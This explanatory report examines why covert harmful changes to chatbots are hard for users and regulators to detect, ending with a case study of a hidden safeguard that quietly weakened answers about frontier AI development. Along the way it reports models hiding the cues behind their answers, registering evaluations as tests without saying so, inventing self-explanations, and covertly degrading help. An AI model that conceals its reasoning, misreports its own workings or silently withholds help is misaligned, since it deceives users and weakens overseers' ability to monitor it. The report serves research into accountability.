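# Why harmful changes to deployed language models are hard to detect

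## What users and regulators can see of a chatbot

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini let people converse with these models, and people consult them about purchases, illnesses, legal problems and work. The models run on computers that the provider (the company offering the chatbot) owns or rents, so the provider can change a chatbot without the user installing anything. The chat window looks the same afterwards, and the name at the top may not change. Outsiders' ability to tell that a change has made the answers worse, or biased them toward the interests of someone other than the user, depends on how the system works and which parts of it they can observe.

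### How a model produces text

Software first splits the user's message into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and code that does arithmetic with them, as OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes the basic procedure for setting the weights, known as training, as guessing, checking and updating. The model receives the start of a sentence, such as "Mary had a little", and produces a probability for each possible next word. An algorithm compares this guess with the actual next word, "lamb", and adjusts the weights to make that word more probable. Later stages of training make the model follow instructions.

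When someone asks a question, the model computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the logits into probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, write it as

$$P(i,T)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the sum runs over the vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting separate from the weights. The software samples one token, drawing it at random according to these probabilities, then adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

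Suppose a chatbot has written "I would buy the" and the next token can only be brand A, B or C, with logits of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises brand A's probability to 87%, and raising the temperature to 2 lowers brand A's to 51%. Two people can therefore ask an unchanged system the same question and get different brands. If a change to the system then adds 0.5 to brand B's logit, its probability at a temperature of 1 rises from 24% to 35%. That would matter a good deal to the makers of all three brands, but each customer still sees only a brand name, without its probability.

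A token's log probability, or logprob, is the logarithm of its probability at a temperature of 1 (for brand A, originally, −0.41). Some providers return logprobs for the most likely tokens along with the text. Researchers use them to test for changes because they show how likely the other brands were, not only which one came out. However, when Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the prompt "x", the logprobs fluctuated around their averages over two weeks. One reason is that a provider's machines process many requests in a batch, and the other requests slightly affect the arithmetic. Another is that successive requests may run on different chips.

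### One question through the served system

The served system is everything that produces the answer a user receives, including the model's weights, the instructions around it, filters, settings and hardware. A model's name covers only part of this system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system combining several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) draws the boundary at the parameters. Standing instructions and a database of documents can greatly influence an answer, but under this definition they are not part of the model because they contain no trained parameters.

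Suppose a user on ChatGPT's free plan types "Which vacuum cleaner should I buy?" The parts that handle the question may not run in exactly the order below, and some may run more than once.

The **system prompt** is a set of standing instructions that the provider places before the user's message, usually unseen by the user. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a study of 407 such prompts from 62 vendors, found that the leaked ones consist mostly of operational instructions, with less text about values or refusals. Adding a sentence that tells the model to favour well-stocked merchants could change which vacuum cleaner it recommends, without any retraining. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) reproduces changes that xAI made within a single week to the prompt behind its "Ask Grok" function, including a line giving the assistant a "fantastic sense of dry humor". OpenAI's *Model Release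 Notes* record a system prompt update on January 22, 2026 that made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational without changing the model's name. *AISPA* (2026), a proposal for auditing system prompts, accepts that secrecy is partly legitimate because it protects the product from attack and guards design choices, but warns that a prompt can make a well-aligned model act against its users' interests, for example by putting engagement ahead of accuracy.

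**Filters** are separate programs that check the message on its way in or the answer on its way out, and can block either. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, describes classifiers that look for cyber and biological misuse while GPT-5.6 is generating its output. They sometimes pause an answer for several seconds and occasionally stop legitimate work. A question about vacuum cleaners should pass, but the provider can move a filter's threshold or add a category of forbidden product without changing the model's weights. Filters also differ between sellers of the same model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored what nine model developers and seven hosting companies disclose about changes after release, and notes that Microsoft's Azure service by default applies content filtering to OpenAI models that OpenAI's own developer service does not.

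The **router** decides which model answers each message. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, which covers that system's tests, risks and safeguards at its release in August 2025, says the router weighed the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and phrases such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training it on signals such as users switching models. Smaller models took over once a user hit a usage limit. That arrangement has since changed, and according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, the free plan now uses GPT-5.6 Luna for both everyday and harder questions, while a paying user who exhausts an allowance for longer thinking may continue with another model. On the Plus and Pro plans, the fast "Instant" setting no longer moves complex questions up to a higher thinking level, but OpenAI says that ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety". The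 same preset can also use different models for different subscribers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Release Notes* for October 26, 2026 say that some may get GPT-6.1 Terra in default presets of the Work product where others get GPT-6.1 Sol.

A model's weights hold no current prices, so a separate retrieval component fetches web pages and product data for the model to use. According to OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, the choice of products depends on the question, the user's saved memories and custom instructions, data from merchants and other third parties, the answer the model would have given before any search, and OpenAI's own policies. When the user picks a product, a second ranking orders the shops that sell it by factors such as availability, price, quality, and whether the shop is the maker or main seller. OpenAI doesn't give the weight of each factor, and it expects the merchant ranking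 to change over time. Using a new data supplier or giving price slightly less weight would not change the model itself.

**The model and its settings.** A provider can change even a model's weights without changing its name. Abraham and Bucknall traced the name deepseek-chat, which the Chinese company DeepSeek offers to developers, through ten documented releases in nineteen months. A provider can also quantize a model, which means storing its weights with fewer digits. This makes the model cheaper to run but sometimes lowers its quality. Of the seven hosting companies, only Together AI disclosed the precision it used for each model. Providers can also change how long a model works on a problem before it answers. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the Standard and Light thinking times of GPT-5.2 Thinking after observing that users preferred faster responses. The same update lowered the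 Extended setting by mistake, and OpenAI restored it on February 4, with the model's name unchanged throughout.

On the free plan, an advertising module may place an ad below the recommendation. OpenAI states in *Ads in ChatGPT* that ads run on systems separate from the chat model and do not influence its answers. The company can change how the module weighs relevance against advertisers' bids without changing the chat model.

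### Who sees which parts

Researchers distinguish three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, a person sees only the text the model produces. Grey-box access adds some extra data, such as logprobs, the log probabilities the model assigns to tokens. White-box access means seeing the model's weights and internal activity. It covers only the model, so someone with the weights might still know nothing about the system prompt or the router that selects which model answers each request.

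| Observer | Level of access | What they see | What they normally do not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer | Black-box | Answers, links, labelled ads, a name in a menu | System prompt, filter settings, exact version |
| Developer | Black-box, sometimes grey-box | Answers, their own instructions, the model name returned | Provider's filters and routing, proof of which model ran |
| Outside researcher | The same; white-box for downloadable models | Their own test results, published documents | The configuration behind a given answer |
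| Regulator | The same, plus what the law lets it demand | Published and required documents | A checkable link from documents to the live system |
| Provider's staff | White-box, depending on their role | Weights, prompts, filters, routing rules | Parts outside their role, and colleagues' unlogged changes |

Consumers can see the least. Seven of the AI developers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample run both a chatbot and a service for software developers. None of the seven discloses which dated version of its model the chatbot is using, and a menu label such as "GPT-5" identifies only the product line.

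Software developers reach a model through an endpoint, an address where a provider makes a named model available to other people's programs. They write their own instructions, so they know what those instructions say, and they choose a model by its label. The provider can point some labels, called aliases, to a newer version, but a dated label should stay with one version. All nine model developers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample offered dated or otherwise versioned labels, but only two published a central list matching aliases to versions. The model list in OpenAI's *Create chat completion* gives dated labels for many models up to GPT-5.5 but none for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6. The label returned with an answer is the provider's own statement, and no model developer in the sample disclosed in its responses which route a request had taken.

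Grey-box access depends on the model. Chauvin and colleagues found in 2025 that 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to several hundred models, returned logprobs on request. In its current guide, OpenAI tells developers to remove logprobs requests and the temperature setting when a GPT-6 model is using its reasoning mode. Developers cannot switch that mode off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. According to OpenRouter, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 also ignores temperature and two related sampling settings. People studying these three models can therefore adjust fewer settings than they can with GPT-4.1, and they cannot get logprobs from the two OpenAI models as they can from GPT-4.1.

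Outside researchers mostly have the same access as paying developers, under the same contract. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine AI developers restrict benchmarking in their terms of service, either outright or through clauses against building competing products, which could plausibly cover benchmarking.

Regulators receive more information than users do. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires documentation and monitoring of general-purpose models, and most large developers publish safety tests. But these are hard to link to the models the public uses. The GPT-5 System Card reports results for systems labelled gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking. Developers can request gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the card does not specify which dated version produced its results. Abraham and Bucknall call this difficulty the verification gap. They found no developer whose public information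 lets an outsider trace an answer to the evaluation of the version that produced it.

The provider's staff can inspect all of this in principle, though a single employee may not know what a colleague has just changed. Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt reached users of Grok on the social network X. Two were blamed at the time on rogue employees and the third on a bad update.

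### The argument from opacity

Opacity is the condition in which a person affected by a system cannot find out how its outputs come about. The worry that providers could change chatbots to their users' harm, and get away with it, rests on an argument with four premises:

1. Outsiders cannot see how an output came about.
2. The provider can alter the served system at any time without notice.
3. Outputs alone seldom reveal the alteration or its purpose.
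4. Users, rivals and regulators can discipline only what they can detect.

So harmful changes can persist.

The second premise concerns what a provider is able to do, so it could hold even for a company that announces every change. The third is needed because people who cannot look inside a system might still work out from its answers what had happened. It covers both whether the answers have changed and why, because a tester might establish that they have changed without knowing the cause, and whether anybody is to blame often depends on the cause.

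The fourth premise is about correction. Suppose the provider secretly makes its chatbot favour vacuum cleaners that earn it a commission. The buyer gets a sensible-looking recommendation and has no earlier answer to compare it with. A competing manufacturer sees its sales fall, but that could have many causes. The regulator receives no complaint. Because nobody cancels a subscription, sues or opens an investigation, the provider has no outside reason to reverse the change. The argument does not require bad intent, since a setting that someone lowered by accident could last for the same reasons. The conclusion is only that harmful changes can persist. How often providers make them is a separate empirical question.

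## Why the workings of a language model are hard to see

The first premise of the argument from opacity is that outsiders cannot see how a model produced an output. This can be true for several reasons. A company may keep a document secret, publish one that most people cannot understand, or have nothing readable to publish because the cause of the output lies in billions of numbers. Different people face different obstacles, and disclosure removes only some of them.

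### Secrecy, expertise and scale

*How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), by Jenna Burrell, distinguishes three forms of opacity. The first is secrecy, where a company or government withholds how a system works, perhaps to protect it from competitors or from people who would game it, or to avoid scrutiny. The second is lack of technical literacy. Reading code is a specialist skill, so most people learn nothing from published code. The third is a mismatch between the mathematics a machine learns and the way people reason. Training adjusts a model's weights until its predictions improve. Nothing in training pushes the weights towards steps or reasons that a person would recognise, so even an expert with full access may be unable to say why the model gave a particular answer.

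Philosophers of science had already described a similar problem in computer simulations. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Paul Humphreys (2009) called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know everything about the process that matters for judging its results. A system prompt can therefore be opaque to a customer but not to the employee who wrote it. A later article, *Opacity thought through*, treats opacity as a matter of degree, so that a method is more opaque the harder it is for people to know and understand why its results arise. This definition suits chatbots better because nobody knows everything relevant about a chatbot. Humphreys's definition would class one as opaque to both the engineer and the customer, even though the engineer knows more about it.

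Kathleen Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020) distinguishes three kinds of knowledge that even experts with access to a system can lack. Functional transparency is knowledge of the general rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out those rules. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened in a particular run, including the hardware and input data used.

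She argues that people can have any one of these without the others. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, ran the same model on two standard software packages and found previously unknown coding errors. They had understood the model well enough, but not how the code carried it out. Telescopes that fly on balloons have a different problem. Cosmic rays can flip individual bits in their data, and nobody could find that error by reading the program.

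Suppose the chatbot from the earlier example begins to favour brand B, and the brand's share of vacuum cleaner recommendations rises from 24% to 35%. The cause could be any of the following.

| Why the chatbot favours brand B | Form of opacity | Who cannot see the cause | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee added "prefer brand B" to the system prompt | Secrecy | Everyone outside the company, and staff who cannot open the prompt | The text of the prompt |
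| The company published new ranking code that gives brand B an edge | Lack of technical literacy | Customers who do not read code | A plain account by someone who does |
| Further training on reviews praising brand B altered the weights | Mismatch with human reasoning; no functional transparency | Anyone who has only the weights, staff included | The training data and, in part, tools that read internal activity |
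| A bug makes the ranking software count brand B's reviews twice | No structural transparency | Staff who know the intended rule but not how the code applies it | A code review, or a second program to compare with |
| A supplier's faulty data listed brand B at half price for a day | No run transparency | Anyone without a record of what the system received that day | A stored log of the inputs |

Secrecy is the easiest of these obstacles to remove, because the company could publish a sentence. It can also add to any of the others. If the company retrained the model without telling outsiders, they would not know about the retraining, and nobody could read the altered weights. The fact that nobody fully understands large neural networks is no reason to withhold a system prompt written in English.

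### What the weights would show

Four of the five causes in the table would leave the model's weights unchanged, so someone who had only the weights would find no trace of the added sentence, the ranking code, the bug or the faulty price.

In the remaining case, retraining, the cause is in the weights but is hard to find. Qwen3-32B, a model anyone can download, has about 32 billion weights, and producing one token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per weight. A person doing one operation a second would need about 2,000 years to produce a single token. Humphreys suggested in 2004 that a computation would become transparent if it were slowed enough for a person to examine each step. Creel replies that a check longer than a lifetime leaves the system opaque in practice, and that even a completed check might not help. With the weights and the input, a person could trace every neuron's response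 in a small network and predict its output, yet still not know why the network gave that output or how much each neuron contributed.

Changes to a model are much easier to detect with the weights from both before and after. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron of a retrained model with the same neuron in the original. This helped them locate the neurons behind behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained in, and they built auditing methods that find such behaviours from the weights. They also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity, and concluded that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. An auditor with both versions of the vacuum cleaner model might find that the neurons related to brand B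 had changed. But only the provider has both versions of the large commercial chatbots.

### Reading a model's internal activity

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is computing from its internal numbers. A model processes text in successive stages called layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Many individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, which frustrated researchers' early hope of giving each one a meaning. For example, one neuron in an image-recognition model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

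One way around this is to train a second program, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few items from a learned dictionary. Researchers then infer what an item stands for from the texts that trigger it most strongly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) notes that these dictionaries have unpredictable gaps and that it can be difficult to infer what an item stands for.

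Their own method produces a description in English. They start with copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a passage about it. Another, the reconstructor, receives only the passage and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the verbalizer for passages that let the reconstructor come close. If $h$ is the original activation, $\hat h$ the rebuilt one and $\bar h$ the average activation, the score is

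$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

where FVE stands for the fraction of variance explained and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over many activations. Always guessing the average activation would score 0 and a perfect copy would score 1. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8, so between a fifth and two-fifths of the variation got lost on the way through English.

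A description can score well and still be false, because training rewards only the reconstruction. Descriptions sometimes mention details that are not in the conversation. To test whether they reflect anything real, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet about grabbing a carrot. The description at the end of that line indicated that the model was going to rhyme on "rabbit". They edited the description to be about a mouse, converted the difference back into numbers and added it to the model's activation. This changed the rhyme about half the time, which is decent evidence of a causal link, though the method clearly misses some things.

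Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a trial of whether Claude would do something destructive while writing code, such as deleting important files. The tool's descriptions of Claude's internal activity showed signs that the model was registering the situation as a test 16% of the time. Claude never wrote anything to that effect, so reading its output alone would not have revealed this. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems, and under 1% on real conversations from users who had let Anthropic train on their data. Nobody can check these figures directly, since there is no independent record of what the model had registered. But a tool that invented these signs would have no obvious reason to do so mainly on tests, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate fell when they rewrote test material to be more realistic.

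A case from the development of Claude Opus 4.6 is closer to the brand B example. Early versions sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language for no apparent reason. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as someone whose first language was Russian. That led researchers to faulty training data in which somebody had translated the questions into English but not the answers. If the same tool were applied to the vacuum cleaner question and kept producing text about a preferred merchant, the provider's staff would have a similar lead, but they would still have to find the instruction or data behind it.

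Such checks take a lot of computation because the verbalizer writes hundreds of tokens for each activation it reads. Anthropic considers it impractical to run the verbalizer on every token of a long conversation. Anthropic released trained versions of the tool for several downloadable models, but outsiders cannot use it on ChatGPT or Claude because they don't have access to those models' activations.

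### How much researchers understand

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that people outside the field are right to be concerned that developers do not understand how their own systems work. Anthropic's interpretability team had for years tried to explain models fully by breaking them into understandable components and describing how these interact to produce a model's behaviour. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted towards work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. A full explanation had proved difficult, but turning activations into text was going better. Anthropic was already building monitors that use this method, though Lindsey does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar shift a year earlier in *A Pragmatic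 Vision for Interpretability*.

Nick Cammarata is much more hopeful in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped popularise the idea that networks mix unrelated concepts together, but now thinks that he and others misread the evidence. The neuron that responded to cats and cars, for instance, was detecting a V shape that both have. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative sides, counted separately) have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure.

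Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on what counts as "one thing". According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings.

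The 90% and the 0.01% could both be about right, because identifying what a neuron responds to is only a small part of explaining an answer. Suppose one neuron responds to household appliances, another to discounts and a third to brand B. A researcher would still have to find out how those three and many thousands of others combined to put brand B ahead of brand A in a particular answer. If Cammarata is right, that work will be easier than most people expected, but nobody has done it for a whole commercial model.

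### Asking the model

A customer can simply ask the chatbot why it recommended brand B, but the model produces its explanation the same way it produced the recommendation, by predicting text that fits the question. It usually has no record of its own computation to draw on.

In the week that OpenAI began testing ads in the United States, a reporter at the trade publication AdExchanger asked ChatGPT why no ads were appearing (*I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were*). ChatGPT answered, with a chart, that ads ran only on mobile devices and the reporter was using a web browser. An OpenAI spokesperson said that this was entirely untrue. The reporter more likely saw no ads because only some of the eligible users were in the test. OpenAI runs ads on systems separate from the chat model, so there was no particular reason for the model to have any information about them, but its answer was as fluent as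 if it had.

A model's explanations of its own reasoning are hard to check, so researchers have built experiments in which they know what influenced the model's answer. Turpin and colleagues, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with a misleading cue. In some trials the user suggested a wrong answer, and in others the correct option in every worked example was (A). The cues lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points. The models gave reasons for their wrong answers but hardly ever mentioned the cue.

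Later models, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, did somewhat better. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues added hints to questions and looked at cases where a hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1's did in 39%.

A line in the system prompt favouring brand B is a similar cue. This evidence suggests that a model that followed it might well cite suction power and battery life to explain its choice. The evidence comes from test questions rather than shopping advice, and the models are now old. However, there are signs that written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written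 reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Asking a model about itself can sometimes produce correct information. Models can sometimes correctly name a concept that researchers have inserted into their activations, according to earlier work by Lindsey that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite. People also sometimes get a chatbot to repeat part of its system prompt. But a customer needs another source to tell a correct account from an invented one, and a good enough source would make asking the model unnecessary.

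### Search engines and social feeds

Opacity does not seem to be new, or to make chatbots a special case by itself. Search companies have kept their ranking formulas secret for decades, social networks do the same with their feeds, and both rely on machine learning that their own engineers cannot fully explain. All three of Burrell's forms of opacity apply to these older systems, and she was writing years before ChatGPT. But the older systems' record gives little reason to be less concerned about chatbots.

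Chatbots make comparison harder than search engines do. A search engine returns a list, so a manufacturer can see that its product fell from second place to sixth. A chatbot returns free text. It can favour brand B by calling it "reliable" and brand A "popular", by mentioning only one brand's faults, or by leaving a brand out. Somebody has to decide how to score such differences before anyone can count them. Customers may also treat the two kinds of answer differently. Alex Yip of the analytics company AppsFlyer told AdExchanger that chatbots' responses are valuable because they are purportedly "complete, ranked and objective". A customer who sees an answer that way has less reason to look at alternatives than someone scanning a page of links.

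The randomness of a model's answers also makes changes hard to detect. In the example, brand A is still the most common recommendation after the change, at 57%, and the model would sometimes have recommended brand B anyway. A customer typically has only one answer, but a tester would need roughly 300 from before the change and 300 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the usual 5% significance level.

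The answer a chatbot gives one user may differ from everyone else's because it depends on the wording of the question and the earlier conversation. Social feeds also vary from person to person. Search results contrast most with chatbot answers because they vary less between people and outsiders can collect them every day. If nobody asked a chatbot a question last month, there is no answer from that time to collect.

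### Whether good answers are enough

Another objection is that users need good answers and don't need to see how they are produced, just as few people know how their vacuum cleaner works. Juan Durán (2026) defends a philosophical version of this view, computational reliabilism, in *Beyond Transparency*. It holds that people can be justified in trusting an algorithm's results if the process behind them is reliable, and that they can have evidence of its reliability without seeing inside. Humphreys had likewise suggested that where scientists cannot remove opacity, they should treat their models as black boxes and improve them by trial and error.

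Insisting on explanations can also do harm. Creel mentions doctors who avoid diagnostic software because it gives no reasons, even when studies show that it reduces errors.

Creel agrees that a system's record of success matters, but objects that people often have no independent way to check a result. The outputs of the two cosmology packages, for example, looked fine until they disagreed. Without an independent check, one of the few ways to catch a mistake is to look at how the system reached its result. This also applies to much of what people ask chatbots. Someone who buys the brand B vacuum cleaner on a chatbot's advice will find out whether it cleans the carpet, but probably not whether brand A was the better buy.

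A further problem with relying on a chatbot's good record is that the system may have changed since it was tested. If a hospital tested a diagnostic program last year and the supplier has since retrained the model, shortened its thinking time or edited its instructions, the results may no longer apply. The hospital would have to know about the change to realise that it should test again. So although reliabilism doesn't depend on seeing how a system works, it does require some way to tell whether the system is still the same.

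## When a change is covert and when it works against the user

The argument from opacity also needs its second premise, that the provider can change the served system at any time without notice. Few would dispute this, since providers' staff routinely edit prompts, move filter thresholds and retrain routers without having to notify users. People who run a downloaded model on their own computers avoid this, but few chatbot users do that. Deciding which changes should worry anyone is harder, because many improve the answers and most users would not want to hear about each one.

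### Change, covertness and harm

A change is a difference between the served system and some baseline. The baseline can be the same system last week, but if the provider built in special treatment from the first day, it has to be the way the system normally handles requests under the same product name. For example, a chatbot might launch with a rule to give worse advice to anyone who mentions a rival shop. The system would not have changed since launch, but those customers would get worse advice than the product name led them to expect.

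A change is covert if the provider has not told affected users about it in a way they can connect to the answers they get. Providers can disclose a change in a document, such as release notes or a system card. They can also give notice at the moment of use, for instance by noting under an answer that a different model wrote it. Disclosure lets journalists and researchers argue about a policy. A customer needs notice, because knowing that some answers are weaker isn't enough to tell whether a particular answer is one of them.

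A change works against a user if it leaves them worse off than the unchanged system would have, judged by what they were trying to do. They might get a poorer answer, or lose money or privacy. Harm in this sense is not always wrong. Someone who wants help making a nerve agent is worse off if the model refuses, but almost everyone would approve of the refusal.

A **covert harmful change** is one that is both covert and harmful to the users it affects, whether or not the provider intended either. Intent matters for blame and for guessing whether the same thing will happen again, but it doesn't change how much a customer loses by acting on bad advice.

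A change can be covert without working against the user. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and its restricted twin Mythos 5, the new model had become worse in some discussions of suicide and self-harm, and Anthropic largely dealt with this by updating the system prompt of claude.ai. Someone in such a conversation would probably not have known about the new instructions, but they were meant to help that person. By contrast, Fable 5's cybersecurity filter gives some users a weaker answer than they wanted, but those users are notified.

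Some bugs are covert harmful changes. For example, OpenAI accidentally cut ChatGPT's Extended thinking time, so users got less than they would expect from the setting's name. A provider cannot disclose a bug it doesn't know about, but once its staff find out, staying silent is a choice. The same issue arose when Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code got worse in early 2026.

Experiments are harder to classify. In an A/B test, a company gives randomly chosen users a different version and compares the results. Anthropic ran such tests before deploying Fable 5 and analysed 40,000 conversations per model in each of two products. The different version may give better or worse answers, and the company often runs the test to find out which. The test is covert if the company doesn't tell participants which version they have. It works against those who get the worse version, even if nobody meant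 to harm them.

Personalisation also gives two people different answers to the same question, for example when ChatGPT uses a customer's saved memories to recommend products. A vacuum cleaner that picks up pet hair well is a better recommendation for a customer who has mentioned owning a dog, but the system works against them if it uses the same memory to infer that they will pay more. An announced restriction may leave a user worse off than either use of the memory, but it isn't covert as long as the announcement appears where the restriction applies.

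One rough check is to imagine the provider telling every affected user about the change. Dog owners would mostly be pleased that the chatbot had remembered their dogs. Customers who learned that a recommendation earned the provider a commission might well look elsewhere, so the arrangement partly depends on their not knowing. The check works less well for safeguards against misuse, since people trying to misuse a system would also object to being stopped.

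### Refusals, withheld help and slant

When a chatbot plainly refuses a request, the user knows that it has not helped and can rephrase the question or go to a competitor. The change behind the refusal may still be covert, because someone asking for the first time cannot tell that the provider widened a filter the night before. A disguised refusal is worse, because the user may stop looking if the chatbot says that no information exists when its instructions actually forbid it to discuss the subject.

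When a model withholds help, nothing in its response has to show it. Suppose a programmer asks for a plan to train a small language model and receives one that works but wastes a third of the computing time. The plan looks complete, and the programmer has never seen the better version. The weakened plan could delay the programmer by weeks, compared with a few minutes for a refusal, and the programmer may blame their own work for the result.

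Slant is the hardest of these to judge because an answer can be slanted even when every sentence in it is true. A chatbot can leave out one side's evidence, for example. There is also often no neutral answer to compare against, particularly in politics, where people disagree about which sources to trust. Comparing the model with its previous version shows that the answers have changed, but not whether the old ones were fairer. The clearest cases are those in which someone has instructed the system to do something unrelated to accuracy, such as protect a named person.

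### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It has the same weights as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to vetted partners, but with extra filters. Three of these covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation (training one model on another's outputs). When one of these three was triggered, an older model took over, and the user could see the switch.

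With a fourth safeguard, Fable 5 would instead answer requests under its own name but less well, and the safeguard would "not be visible to the user". It applied to requests "targeting frontier LLM development", such as those involving pipelines for the first stage of training, systems for spreading training across many machines, and the design of AI chips. Anthropic described this on page 13 of the 319-page system card, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. Anthropic later replaced the passage, but critics had already copied it, including in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. The original passage named three methods of weakening the answers.

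**Prompt modification** means changing the text that the model receives. For example, the provider could remove details from the question or add an instruction to keep the answer general. The user sees only what they typed.

**Steering vectors** act on the model's activations. Researchers find a direction $v$ in these lists of numbers that goes with some behaviour, such as giving detailed technical advice. While the model is running, software replaces an activation $h$ with

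$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push and a negative value pushes away from the behaviour. The prompt and the stored weights stay as they were.

**Parameter-efficient fine-tuning** trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In a common version, a large table of weights $W$ becomes $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are much smaller tables. If $W$ has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million numbers. With 16 columns in $B$ and 16 rows in $A$, those two tables contain about 262,000 numbers in total, or 0.4% as many. A provider can apply the additional weights to some requests and not others.

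None of these is easy to tune. Early prototypes made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, in a way Anthropic compared to distress. The company monitored for this before launch.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but that traffic is spread unevenly across users. Someone who asks Claude for recipes would probably never encounter the safeguard, while an engineer who builds training systems might encounter it every working day.

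Researchers objected within hours. Goldman (2026) collected many of the complaints in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called the hidden restriction "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called it "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the suspicion that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected instead that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's, which would advance the frontier and concentrate power. Notifying users would address Lambert's complaint and part of Ball's, but not Howard's.

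The company had one set of reasons for the restriction and another for hiding it. It restricted the requests because it feared speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms already forbade using Claude to develop competing models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, adds a national security reason: Anthropic did not want Claude to help adversaries of the United States optimise their chips. (Quiroz-Gutierrez also describes the original safeguard as a switch to a weaker model, which the original card had ruled out.)

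Anthropic gave practical reasons for the secrecy in a statement that Simon Willison (2026) reproduces. It said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to be robust against people probing it. The company said it could aim an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release the model sooner, with very few false alarms.

On June 10, a day after the release, Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It revised the system card on June 11. Anthropic now sends flagged requests in its apps to the latest Opus model (Claude Opus 4.8 at the time) and shows the user which model answered. In its developer service, it blocks flagged requests by default and gives the general category of the reason. Developers can choose to have an Opus model answer instead, and the response records the switch. Anthropic kept the restriction, though Willison would have preferred that it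 drop it.

The new arrangement probably stops more harmless requests. Anthropic warned of additional false positives and wrote in the revised card that it had prioritized coverage over precision to launch quickly. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined the company the month before, found the launch safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

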